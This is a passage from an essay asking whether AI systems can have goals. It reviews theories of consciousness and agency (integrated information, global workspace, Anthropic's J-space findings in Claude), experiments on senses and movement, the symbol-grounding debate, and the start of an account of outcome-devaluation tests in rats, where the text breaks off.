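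The Class I device was supposed to be a thermostat, even though an ordinary thermostat loses information about the temperature. The simulation avoids this loss by having a timer flip the switch independently of the input, which makes the input recoverable. But a thermostat whose switching ignores the temperature can't regulate it. Kagan and colleagues also write that a thermostat stays in Class I even if it adjusts its own threshold. But if its past outputs drive the adjustment, as in the alarm, it fits their equations for Class III.

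The boundary between Class II and Class III is no clearer. An ordinary memristor outputs a current that changes its resistance, and therefore how it responds to the next voltage. Its output also seems to alter the transformation it performs. Kagan and colleagues answer that only the memristor's state changes, while its governing parameters stay fixed. But they put artificial recurrent neural networks in Class III, and a trained recurrent network usually also has fixed weights and a changing state.

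Language models raise the same difficulty. While a model generates text, its weights $\theta$ are normally fixed and its context grows. If the whole context counts as stored state, the model applies one fixed rule to it and belongs to Class II. But one could instead treat only the latest token $x$ as the input, and everything before it as part of the rule:

$$\mathcal{T}_t[x]=p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x).$$

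Treating language models like recurrent networks would put them in Class III whenever they generate text, because the rule would change with every token they produce. This change can affect behavior: after a repair fails, an agent will often respond differently to the same error message. A single pass through the network would stay in Class II, because nothing in it updates the rule.

Anyone can redescribe a Class III system as a Class II system with a larger state, by counting the changing rule as part of the state and $\mathcal{G}$ as part of a fixed rule. The classes are useful for comparing systems described in the same way, but they can't show on their own that a model with frozen weights isn't an agent.

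It is also unclear why agency should require a changing rule. A driverless taxi with a fixed map and a fixed planning program would still represent the bakery and compare routes to it, so it would be goal-directed even if its actions never changed how it planned. Kagan and colleagues could reply that they mean a richer kind of agency, but they would then need to explain why that kind requires adaptation.

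Kagan and colleagues also mix agency with consciousness in one of their examples. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex but can respond to things they report not seeing. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this may be Class II processing, and note that the patients report no sense of agency over these responses. But a sense of agency is an experience, and a patient who lacked it might still have moved a hand in order to avoid an obstacle.

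### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. According to *Computing Integrated Information* (2016), its central proposal is that a physical system's degree of consciousness is identical to its maximum level of integrated information. The basic idea is that a conscious system is more than the sum of its parts. To measure this, one cuts the system in two and calculates how much the cut changes what its present state determines about its past and future.

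A pair of units, A and B, can show how this works. Each is either on (1) or off (0), and at every step each copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. Now cut the connection from A to B, and let B receive a random signal instead. A will still switch off, but B has only a 50% chance of switching on, so the probability of that next state falls from 1 to 0.5. In bits, the loss is

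$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.5}=1.$$

Cutting the connection from B to A also loses 1 bit. The integrated information, phi, is the loss from the *least* damaging cut:

$$\varphi=\min_{c}\;\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s)}{p_c(s'\mid s)},$$

where $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the next state and $p_c$ is the probability after cut $c$. For this pair, phi is 1 bit.

In a second pair, B copies A as before, but A takes no input from B and always switches off. If A is on and B is off, the next state is again certain to be A off and B on. Cutting the connection from A to B loses 1 bit, as it did in the first pair. But no connection runs from B to A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing. Phi is therefore zero, even though both pairs went from the same state to the same next state.

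The same reasoning applies to any purely feedforward network. Its later parts never influence its earlier ones, so there is always a cut that changes nothing.

This calculation is simplified. The full theory also considers how well the present state specifies the past, uses its own measure of information, and has to identify which group of units forms the system. *System Integrated Information* (2022) gives an example in which adding units one at a time steadily increases the information that a candidate system specifies. Integrated information is highest for the complete group of five, which is the only one without a weak point where a cut would do little damage. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) explains that since the theory's third version, theorists have written a small phi for the integration of mechanisms within a system and a capital phi for that of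 the system as a whole.

The theory applies to physical causes and effects, so in the case of a language model it applies to the computer chip. A single pass through the model is feedforward, which would suggest a phi of zero, but the chip itself contains loops. A common type of memory cell, for example, has two components that each feed the other, much like the first pair of units. The theory's implications for a computer therefore depend on its wiring, and could be much the same whether it was running a chatbot or a spreadsheet.

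### The unfolding objection

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection known as the unfolding argument. If the pair of units that copy each other runs for three steps, an engineer could build a feedforward network with the same result by making a copy of both units for each step and connecting each copy only to the next. The original pair has a phi of 1 bit and the unfolded network has a phi of zero, but both give the same output for the same input. A much larger recurrent network, such as one that controlled a person's speech, could be unfolded in the same way for any limited stretch of time. Both versions would produce the same reports of experience, so no experiment that relies on reports or other behaviour could show that only one of them was conscious.

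Feedback and integrated information usually go along with efficiency. The unfolded network, for example, needs many more units than the one with loops. But *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feedforward systems with exactly as many states as their recurrent counterparts, so both need the same amount of memory.

Defenders of the theory don't regard this as a refutation. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states that the theory implies systems with equivalent functions can differ in consciousness. Supporters hope to confirm the theory in people, for instance by checking whether integrated information peaks in the parts of the brain that clinical evidence links to consciousness. Success would support the theory, but it wouldn't provide a way to check what the theory implies about the unfolded network, where the usual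 evidence of reports and behaviour can't help.

The objection is even more damaging to using the theory to deny that a system has goals. Suppose an engineer replaces a taxi's recurrent route planner with an unfolded copy. Phi falls to zero, but the taxi still stores the destination, compares routes and turns around when a road is closed, so it is as goal-directed as before.

### Global workspace theory

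In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, which work in parallel and mostly without access to one another's results. In his theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared "workspace" and the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Someone who hears a kettle whistle can then mention it, remember it or get up to turn it off.

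The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this into a theory about neurons with long connections across the brain. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes two signs that something has entered the workspace. One is ignition, in which activity suddenly grows and spreads across the brain about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears. Activity from a stimulus too faint to notice soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes produces ignition and sometimes doesn't, and intermediate responses are rare. The other sign is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

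Dehaene and Naccache hold that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something. Philosophers who distinguish access consciousness from experience would say the theory explains only access.

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used this and several other theories to assess AI systems. They turned each theory into a list of "indicator properties" that an investigator could look for inside a system, and treated a system as a better candidate for consciousness the more of these it had. They concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one. A journal version followed in 2025. Their indicators for a global workspace are

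- specialised modules that work in parallel
- a workspace with limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck
- broadcast of its contents to all the modules
- selection of new contents in a way that depends on what is already there.

Another of their indicators is agency, which means learning from feedback and choosing outputs so as to pursue goals. On this approach, having goals is some evidence of consciousness. A system without the other indicators may still have goals, so an investigator has to check for goals separately.

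Butlin and Long have since pointed out a weakness in their method. In the 2026 commentary, they and two colleagues write that scientists developed theories like this one to explain how conscious and unconscious states differ in humans. Such a theory can leave out anything both kinds of state share, such as living cells or a body. If consciousness requires one of those things, an AI system could have every listed feature and still not be conscious.

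### The search for a workspace in Claude

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that its language model Claude has something like a global workspace. People can usually put conscious thoughts into words, so the researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later.

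Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activity in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in it would affect the final layer at that position and every later one, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ links patterns in layer $\ell$ to words. Averaging is meant to pick out patterns that the model could readily put into words in many contexts, rather than those that happen to affect its output in one. The researchers call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

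The researchers then tested whether the model used these patterns for anything besides speaking. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the pattern for it became active before Claude responded. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude was answering questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to match China, which suggests that different processes in the network were using the same representation.

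Much of the model's behavior does not depend on the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, chose Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the most active contents of the J-space left Claude's fluency intact but reduced its multi-step reasoning almost to zero. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity.

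Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, and they suggested further tests based on experiments with people. In one test, a passage implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and Claude had to name either that concept or a different one of the same type. Removing the concept from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name it, but made Claude fail about five times as often when it had to name a different one. The early J-space seems to help Claude hold back an obvious answer, which Dehaene and Naccache compare to the role of the prefrontal cortex.

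Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the human workspace. The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, far more than the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, although later analysis suggested that these concepts amount to about six coherent ideas. Some evidence points to all-or-nothing entry when the input is ambiguous, but they still want a full demonstration of ignition. The brain keeps its workspace active through recurrent loops, whereas each pass through Claude runs in one direction. They think this difference may be partly offset because successive layers can carry out successive steps of a calculation, and each word the model produces becomes part of the input to the next pass.

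In the same set of commentaries, Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, because separate mechanisms might make different representations accessible. They also note that the researchers haven't found clear modules for a workspace to connect.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, reproduced the main results on the model Qwen 3.6 27B. He considered a simpler explanation of the swaps. When a model names the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might just add a general "Frenchness" to the idea of a capital and get Paris, with no intermediate step. If so, replacing "Paris" in the middle layers should work about as well as replacing "France". In Anthropic's experiments, replacing the country worked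 much better. In Nanda's replication, the two replacements had comparable effects on some prompts, but he found other evidence for intermediate steps convincing, such as arithmetic results appearing in the right order. He takes no position on whether any of this amounts to a global workspace.

The most hostile reply, *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, appeared in the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's newsletter. It objects that the researchers chose patterns for their connection to future words and then presented reportability as a sign of consciousness. If consciousness is simply the availability of information for report, reports can never conflict with the theory, so no experiment can test it. The reply also cites an early outside analysis in which several open models lacked the sharp division into input, workspace and output layers that Anthropic had shown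 for one version of Claude.

This is a good objection to treating the J-space as a detector of experience, but it is less convincing against the other results. The researchers chose patterns that affect what the model says. When they removed those patterns, the model still spoke fluently, but its multi-step reasoning collapsed. The selection method did not guarantee this result, and one might have expected fluent speech to suffer most.

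Anthropic says the experiments don't show whether Claude can have experiences. They have some bearing on agency, because they show a model using internal representations to work something out before it answers. Butlin and colleagues think this should make people more open to the idea that such models weigh options against their goals. But a model can work out how many legs a spider has without trying to bring anything about, so a test for goals has to detect more than internal reasoning.

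### Arguments that consciousness depends on life

Three years before Anthropic's study, the neuroscientists Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and James Shine compared language models with the brains of mammals and concluded that the case for conscious models was weak. They pointed out that the models received text rather than the rich sensory contact animals have with the world. The models also lacked the loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, that many researchers link to awareness, and they had not gone through anything like the evolution and development of a living creature.

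The point about loops has become harder to assess. Anthropic's results suggest that a network can, to some extent, make information widely available in a single pass. This affects the point if loops matter because they make information widely available, but not if the loops themselves matter, as integrated information theory implies.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In earlier work he traced the feeling of being a self to the way the brain perceives and predicts the condition of its own body. This resembles the argument that goals come from self-maintenance, but Seth is trying to explain experience rather than goals. He accepts that today's AI systems are arguably intelligent in some ways.

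Seth made a related case in *Nature* in 2026 with Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block. They concluded that, however intelligent it becomes, "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious" (quoted in Fleming, 2026, *Unconscious by default?*). Steve Fleming, who studies self-awareness at University College London, finds both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious. In his reply, published on 1 December, he mainly objects that the *Nature* article defines intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". Anything a cognitive scientist could measure in an AI system then counts as intelligence, however closely it resembles a function linked to consciousness in people. The definition therefore rules out in advance any experimental evidence of AI consciousness.

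Storing a destination, planning a route and changing it when the road closes are all functions, so they count as part of intelligence under Seth, Block and Tononi's definition. An AI system could therefore have goals in this sense even if their conclusion about consciousness is right.

Fleming and Shea have argued that it is an empirical question whether functions such as goal-directed planning depend on overlooked details of brains and bodies. Fleming thinks it would be arbitrary to assume that only consciousness could depend on them. Even if researchers found such details, engineers might be able to reproduce them in silicon.

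He also expects the idea of consciousness to change as the idea of life did. In the nineteenth century, many people thought that living things must contain a special vital force. Biologists never found one. They explained heredity, metabolism and growth separately, and people lost interest in what the extra ingredient was. His prediction is about the future of the science and doesn't show that a present-day model is conscious.

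### Six systems compared

The table compares six systems on four properties from these theories. The thermostat is the simple kind with a metal strip, and the robot is a vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout. The entries for language models assume fixed weights, and their broadcast entries rely on Anthropic's results for Claude.

| System | Memory | Recurrence | Adaptation | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
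| Thermostat | at most, whether it is already on | only through the room it heats | none | none |
| One pass through a language model | the text it receives | none | none | some, from middle layers to later ones |
| Language model generating text | its growing context | through the words it has produced | within the context | as above, in each pass |
| AI agent with stored memory | context and saved notes | through words, tools and files | can last from one task to the next | as above, once notes are in the context |
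| Robot vacuum cleaner | its map | through the room, and often in its software | it updates the map | depends on the software |
| Mouse | from seconds to years | throughout the brain | its brain changes as it learns | yes, according to workspace theorists |

The second, third and fourth rows can describe the same network, so an agent may have recurrence even if a single pass through its network does not. Recurrence through written words still differs from recurrence in a brain. A mouse's brain stays active when nothing is happening, whereas a language model does nothing between passes. Only the words it produced and the stored results of earlier passes carry over to the next one.

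A system that lacks a proposed condition for consciousness may still have goals. To conclude that a system without recurrence has no goals, someone would have to show that consciousness requires recurrence and that goals require consciousness. Integrated information theory and global workspace theory address only the first claim. Kagan and colleagues, however, propose adaptation as a condition for agency. If they are right, a system that never adapts isn't an agent, whether or not it is conscious.

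## Experiments on what senses and movement contribute

Language models learn mostly from text. They have never smelled bread or bumped into a table, and some people think they therefore can't be agents in any serious sense. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao uses an argument of this kind against the fear of superintelligent AI, which he considers as senseless as the fear of ghosts.

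Rao thinks that, beyond simple cases, talk of an AI's "intentions" makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that AI. He thinks this requires "worldlike" experience, meaning experiences that fit together as experience of one world with oneself in it. Human experience has much of this structure. People can handle nearby things in three dimensions, things farther away shift predictably as people walk past them, and distant mountains look almost flat. A baby can learn to tell itself from its surroundings because the surroundings exist and have this structure.

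Two properties help a system get such experience. Situatedness means having a particular place in space and time, with a boundary between oneself and the rest of the world. Embodiment means consisting of matter that one cares about, for example by trying to protect it. Robots can have both, but Rao says that models like GPT-3, which learned from what he calls a "junk-heap" of text, have neither. He thinks such a model has, at best, something like a dream, with an order in time but no distances, bodies or physics. He allows, though, that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, may have had a very limited worldlike experience.

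This is mainly an argument about consciousness. Rao has little objection to simple goals, and he accepts that a thermostat keeping a room at a set temperature has a basic kind of intention. His definition of embodiment would also do little to explain where goals come from, because a system that tries to protect its body already has a goal.

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, replied in an online discussion of the essay that people can build robot bodies if AI turns out to need them. They could also train an AI in a simulated body. If Rao were right, engineers would know what to add, but that wouldn't mean AI could never have it. Rao calls robots a much more promising route, although he thinks they are about as likely to lead to a dangerous superintelligence as people are to find ghosts.

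Another commenter pointed out that the internet is connected to the physical world. A network could receive signals from webcams, seismographs, microphones and space telescopes, and it could act through traffic lights and robotic arms. Rao could answer that many separate feeds don't add up to one point of view. That may matter for whether the network has experiences, but having goals depends on whether it can represent a result and act to bring it about. Experiments provide more evidence on whether a system can do that without certain senses.

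### How people and machines combine their senses

One candidate for what machines lack is sensory integration, the combining of signals from several senses into one estimate of the world. Psychologists have an exact account of how to do this well. Suppose that vision gives an estimate $\hat S_V$ of an object's height and touch gives an estimate $\hat S_T$. Each is right on average, but each contains random error, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the most precise combined estimate is

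$$\hat S = w_V\hat S_V + w_T\hat S_T,\qquad w_V=\frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2+1/\sigma_T^2},\qquad w_T=1-w_V,$$

and its variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2}.$$

Suppose a box looks 10 cm tall, with a variance of 1, and feels 12 cm tall, with a variance of 4. Vision gets a weight of $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$ and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate is $0.8\times10+0.2\times12=10.4$ cm, with a variance of $4/5=0.8$. Touch is much less reliable than vision here, but including it still gives a better estimate than vision alone. A plain average of the two would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring touch.

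Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four observers judged which of two raised bars was taller. They saw the bars on a three-dimensional display and felt them with finger and thumb, using devices that pushed back as a solid object would. The researchers first measured each sense separately. By touch, observers could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the bar's height, or 4.7 mm. By sight, the difference had to be about 4% when the picture was clear and 20% when the researchers added heavy visual noise.

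These thresholds are proportional to the size of the random errors, so their squares can replace the variances in the formula, which then gives vision a weight of about 0.82 for the clear picture and 0.15 for the noisiest one. To test predictions like these, Ernst and Banks made some bars look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than they felt. None of the observers noticed the mismatch. Their judgements followed the seen height when the picture was clear and moved toward the felt height as the picture got noisier, much as the formula predicted. Observers could also detect smaller differences with both senses than with either alone.

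The noise changed unpredictably from one trial to the next, so the observers' nervous systems must have set the weights within the one second each bar was present. Ernst and Banks suggest that each of many neurons could respond most strongly to a particular height, and that a blurry picture would spread the response over more of them. Multiplying the visual pattern of responses by the tactile one would then favour the sharper pattern without any explicit calculation of variances.

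Later experiments extend the result. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* found that people adjust the weights they give to sight and touch when a tool changes how sensitive their touch is. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, studied two cues within touch. A person holding a disk by its edge can judge its size from the distance between finger and thumb and from how its curve dents the skin. They compared optimal weighting with relying on the better cue alone and with taking a plain average, and concluded that people weight the cues optimally.

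Engineers use the same rule. Among the works that Ernst and Banks cite for it is a 1990 book on data fusion. A car's navigation system typically predicts its position from its speed and direction, then corrects the prediction with a satellite reading. A standard method for this, the Kalman filter, moves the first estimate part of the way toward the second:

$$\hat S=\hat S_V+K(\hat S_T-\hat S_V),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2}.$$

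With the numbers for the box, $K$ is 0.2 and the result is again 10.4 cm.

Sensory integration therefore doesn't divide people from machines. It doesn't divide things with goals from things without them either. A weather station that merges two thermometer readings by this formula integrates them perfectly, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. Someone reaching for a glass in the dark has only touch to go on and still has the goal of drinking. Losing a sense in these experiments made people's estimates less precise, which is a loss of skill. (Integration here is also a narrower idea than global broadcast or integrated information, since it concerns only how good one estimate is.)

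### Kittens that moved and kittens that rode

Receiving several signals may matter less than being able to change them. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on ten pairs of kittens they had raised in the dark. They put each pair in a lit carousel, where one kitten could walk around and its movements pulled the other along in a carriage. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the first kitten's view changed because of its own steps.

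The researchers then tested whether the kittens would stretch out their paws when carried toward a surface, blink at an approaching object, and avoid the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a drop beneath it. The active kittens behaved normally, but the passive ones failed and seemed unable to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Before the first session, all the kittens had followed moving objects with their eyes and their pupils had reacted to light, so the failures weren't due to a problem with their eyes.

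The experiment was meant to decide between two explanations of how animals learn to guide their movements by sight. One was that they need to associate the senses with one another. The other, which the result favoured, was that they need to see the effects of their own movements. A passive kitten could use its legs in the dark between sessions and see while in the carriage, but it had no chance to learn how its own movements changed what it saw.

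The passive kittens lacked a skill, probably only for a short time. When the researchers retested two of them after two more days in the light, both had developed normal responses. Held and Hein didn't test what the kittens wanted, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a passive kitten had fewer goals than its partner. It may have wanted to reach its mother just as much but been more likely to fall on the way.

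Active movement can also make a difference to machines. Roboticists inspired by the kitten experiment let a mobile robot's visual system develop while the robot either moved itself or was moved passively. They used a learning rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. The robot's visual units came to respond to different patterns in the two conditions, and its behaviour differed too. This suggests that some of what the kittens gained from walking doesn't depend on being an animal.

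### Neurons that played Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, studied feedback in a system with almost no body. They grew layers of mouse or human neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it to a version of the game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells according to the ball's position. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

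When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The researchers were testing a theory that neurons act to make their input less surprising. If the theory was right, the cells should have learned to avoid whatever led to the unpredictable stimulation.

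The first comparison covered 399 sessions. In 239 of them, neurons that received information about the ball controlled the paddle. The rest were controls, in which the paddle was moved by, for example, random noise, a chip without cells, or neurons that received no information about the ball. Rallies got longer between the first five minutes and the last fifteen only when the neurons received that information. The human cells started worse than most of the controls and finished better than all of them.

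A second set of 486 sessions varied the feedback:

- In the full condition, hits and misses had the consequences just described.
- In the silent condition, a pause replaced the feedback stimulation, after which the ball restarted in a random direction.
- With no feedback, a missed ball simply bounced back and play went on.

Only the cultures with full feedback improved significantly during a session. Those in the silent condition did better than those without feedback, but by a smaller margin than the full-feedback cultures. The cultures without feedback still received sensory signals about the ball's position, but nothing in their input depended on whether they had missed it, much as the passive kittens' views didn't depend on their own steps.

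It is less clear what the cells learned. Kagan and colleagues use "sentience" to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions", which is much weaker than being conscious. They call the behaviour goal-directed, but the experiment only shows that it was outcome-directed. The cells came to hit the ball more often under varied conditions, but nobody found a representation of a hit or of how moving the paddle would lead to one. Kagan and colleagues note that regular stimulation might have stabilised useful connections while noise disrupted the others, which wouldn't require any such representation. The cultures also seemed to start from scratch in each new session.

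Kagan works for Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that develops computers containing living neurons, so he has a commercial interest in impressive results. The data are public, and the comparison between kinds of feedback doesn't depend on calling the cells sentient. In this study, removing feedback eliminated the cells' improvement at hitting the ball, which is more than making their play less precise. It didn't take away an existing goal, though, because the cells had no tendency to hit the ball before they learned one. The researchers also chose the result, which they call "externally defined", so being alive didn't make playing Pong the neurons' own purpose.

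### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke thought that someone born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but could not understand colour. If he was right, a language model should understand much less, because it lacks every sense. The psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested part of this idea in 2019. They asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to compare animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on every feature except colour.

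Blind participants seemed to work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They would infer, for example, that a bat has the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird. If they had mainly remembered what others told them, such as that elephants are grey, they would probably have agreed with sighted participants about colour, which sighted people found the easiest feature to put into words. But the groups disagreed most about colour.

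In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues compared how blind and sighted people reason about colour. Blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. Blind participants could also make the same kind of inference about objects the researchers invented.

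Lack of sight therefore changed what people knew, mainly about the colours of particular things, but it didn't remove their goals. A blind woman can want a red scarf, know why red will stand out in a crowd, and go to a shop to buy one. She may need someone to tell her which scarf is red, which is a limit on her skill in that task. These studies don't show that language alone would be enough, though, because blind people also touch, hear and move.

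In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating language by comparing human ratings of about 4,400 words with language models' ratings of the same words. Some ratings were unrelated to the body, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others concerned the senses, such as how strongly people experience a thing by smell, and others concerned movement, such as how much people use their hands or feet in dealing with it. The models' ratings were most like people's when they were unrelated to the body, less alike for the senses, and least alike for movement.

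Models that were also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision. But these models, GPT-4 and Gemini, differed from their text-only predecessors in other ways too, so it is hard to be sure that the images explain the whole difference. The models are also several generations old. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people rarely describe their routine movements in writing.

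Xu's study concerns the content of concepts and didn't test for goals. A model with a poor idea of how heavy a suitcase feels might give someone with three suitcases only four minutes to change trains, but it would still be planning the journey, though badly.

### Whether a model's states are about anything

One could object that such a model isn't planning a journey, because nothing inside it is about trains or suitcases. Philosophers use the term *grounding* for the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing it is about. If a system's states aren't about anything beyond text, it can't represent a result in the world, so it can't have one as a goal. This would be a good reason to deny that a language model has such goals.

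Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem in 1990 with a person trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up each unknown symbol would lead the person to more unknown symbols, but never to the things the symbols refer to, such as horses. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models. In their story, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the line and answers in one person's place, although it has never seen the objects they discuss, such as coconuts, and doesn't know that the signals mean anything.

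In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models can still connect words to things in the world, and not only to other words. They separate five meanings of "grounding". Four of them connect a representation to other representations, such as a sensory image, other words, what a conversation partner means, or entries in a database. The fifth, referential grounding, connects it to the thing itself. Attaching a camera therefore doesn't automatically provide referential grounding. Inside the network, a picture of a horse is another array of numbers, and someone still has to explain why that array is about a horse.

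Their explanation draws on theories of how states of the brain come to be about things. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges. According to these theories, they represent edges because of two facts:

1. Their activity carries information about edges, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. Evolution or learning kept them because they carry that information, which gives them the function of detecting edges.

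The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. In a well-known illusion, people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. Some neurons respond to these edges, and this counts as a mistake because their function is to detect real edges.

Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People who have seen horses write about them, so text contains information about horses. Most people have never handled uranium and know about it just as indirectly, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

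For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stages of training. Suppose a model often names Sydney as the capital of Australia because Sydney comes up so often in writing about the country, but graders prefer answers naming Canberra. Training then strengthens whatever internal states help the model get such facts right, so success depends on how the world is and not only on which word usually comes next. They argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough by itself. One small network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered position.

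One difficulty is that graders can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all shared a mistake about Australia, training would strengthen it, so perhaps the function of the model's states is to track graders' opinions. But a teacher who marks geography homework can strengthen a pupil's mistakes in the same way, and nobody concludes that the pupil's beliefs are about the teacher. When graders check answers against an atlas, success also depends on what the world is like.

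If a computer filled a network with random weights that happened to match a trained model's exactly, the copy would behave identically. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would be about nothing, because no training had given them a function. If the copy ran a driverless taxi, it would deliver passengers as well as the original, and many people would say that it was goal-directed from the first trip. They can deny that a history is required or say that the copy only appears to have a destination, but the trained model has the required history either way.

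A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper objected that their account is too broad, because engineers also tune simple controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. A thermostat's strip does seem to qualify, since it carries information about temperature and a manufacturer chose it for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they think that having meaningful states falls far short of understanding, agency or consciousness. Grounding would then be necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient.

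Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but says the problem remains unsolved. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, thinks language never depended on grounding, even in people, because language models can produce coherent speech using only the relations between words. If he is right, a lack of grounding doesn't distinguish models from human speakers. But coherent speech isn't enough for reaching a destination, since a taxi whose map had no connection to the streets could describe a route well but couldn't follow it.

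### Models trained on pictures and on action

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system can have more senses without being better grounded. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded it only for making the match, not for getting anything else about the world right, so they doubt that its states are about the things in the pictures. They also discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so in their view having a body added nothing to what the model's states were about.

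The same reasoning applies to agents that work on software. An agent repairing a program has no eyes or hands, but it has more direct access to the files than a person reading them on a screen. If its weights stay fixed, its test results guide its next step but don't give its internal states any new function through training. When developers train a model on the results of its work, as Cursor does with users' reactions to Composer, those results influence which internal states training preserves.

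Robotics has moved in this direction. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series models. Developers train these models on images, language, and records of the robot's movements and body position. At least some of the models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in a particular way. This answers part of Rao's complaint, since such a robot has a place, a boundary and a view that changes when it moves, although it needn't care what happens to its body.

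Training on action also gives a robot the kind of information the passive kittens missed, about how its movements change what it sees. This should make the robot more skilful and perhaps give it a better idea of what "heavy" means. But a robot that reliably puts cups in the sink could still be acting from habit rather than pursuing a goal, and its cameras and arms would be the same in either case.

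## Behavioural tests for goals in animals and AI systems

Psychologists who study rats have long had to tell apart the two kinds of control that Dung distinguishes, habitual and goal-directed. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food it expects, or only because pressing has so often brought food before, and counting presses won't show which. In a test called outcome devaluation, psychologists make the food less attractive and check whether the rat presses less, without any further training on the lever. They class the pressing as goal-directed if it drops and as a habit if it continues as before. The test measures only behaviour, so researchers can apply it to anything that learns to produce a result, whatever it is made of.

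### Rats that stop pressing and rats that carry on

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe it, the experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
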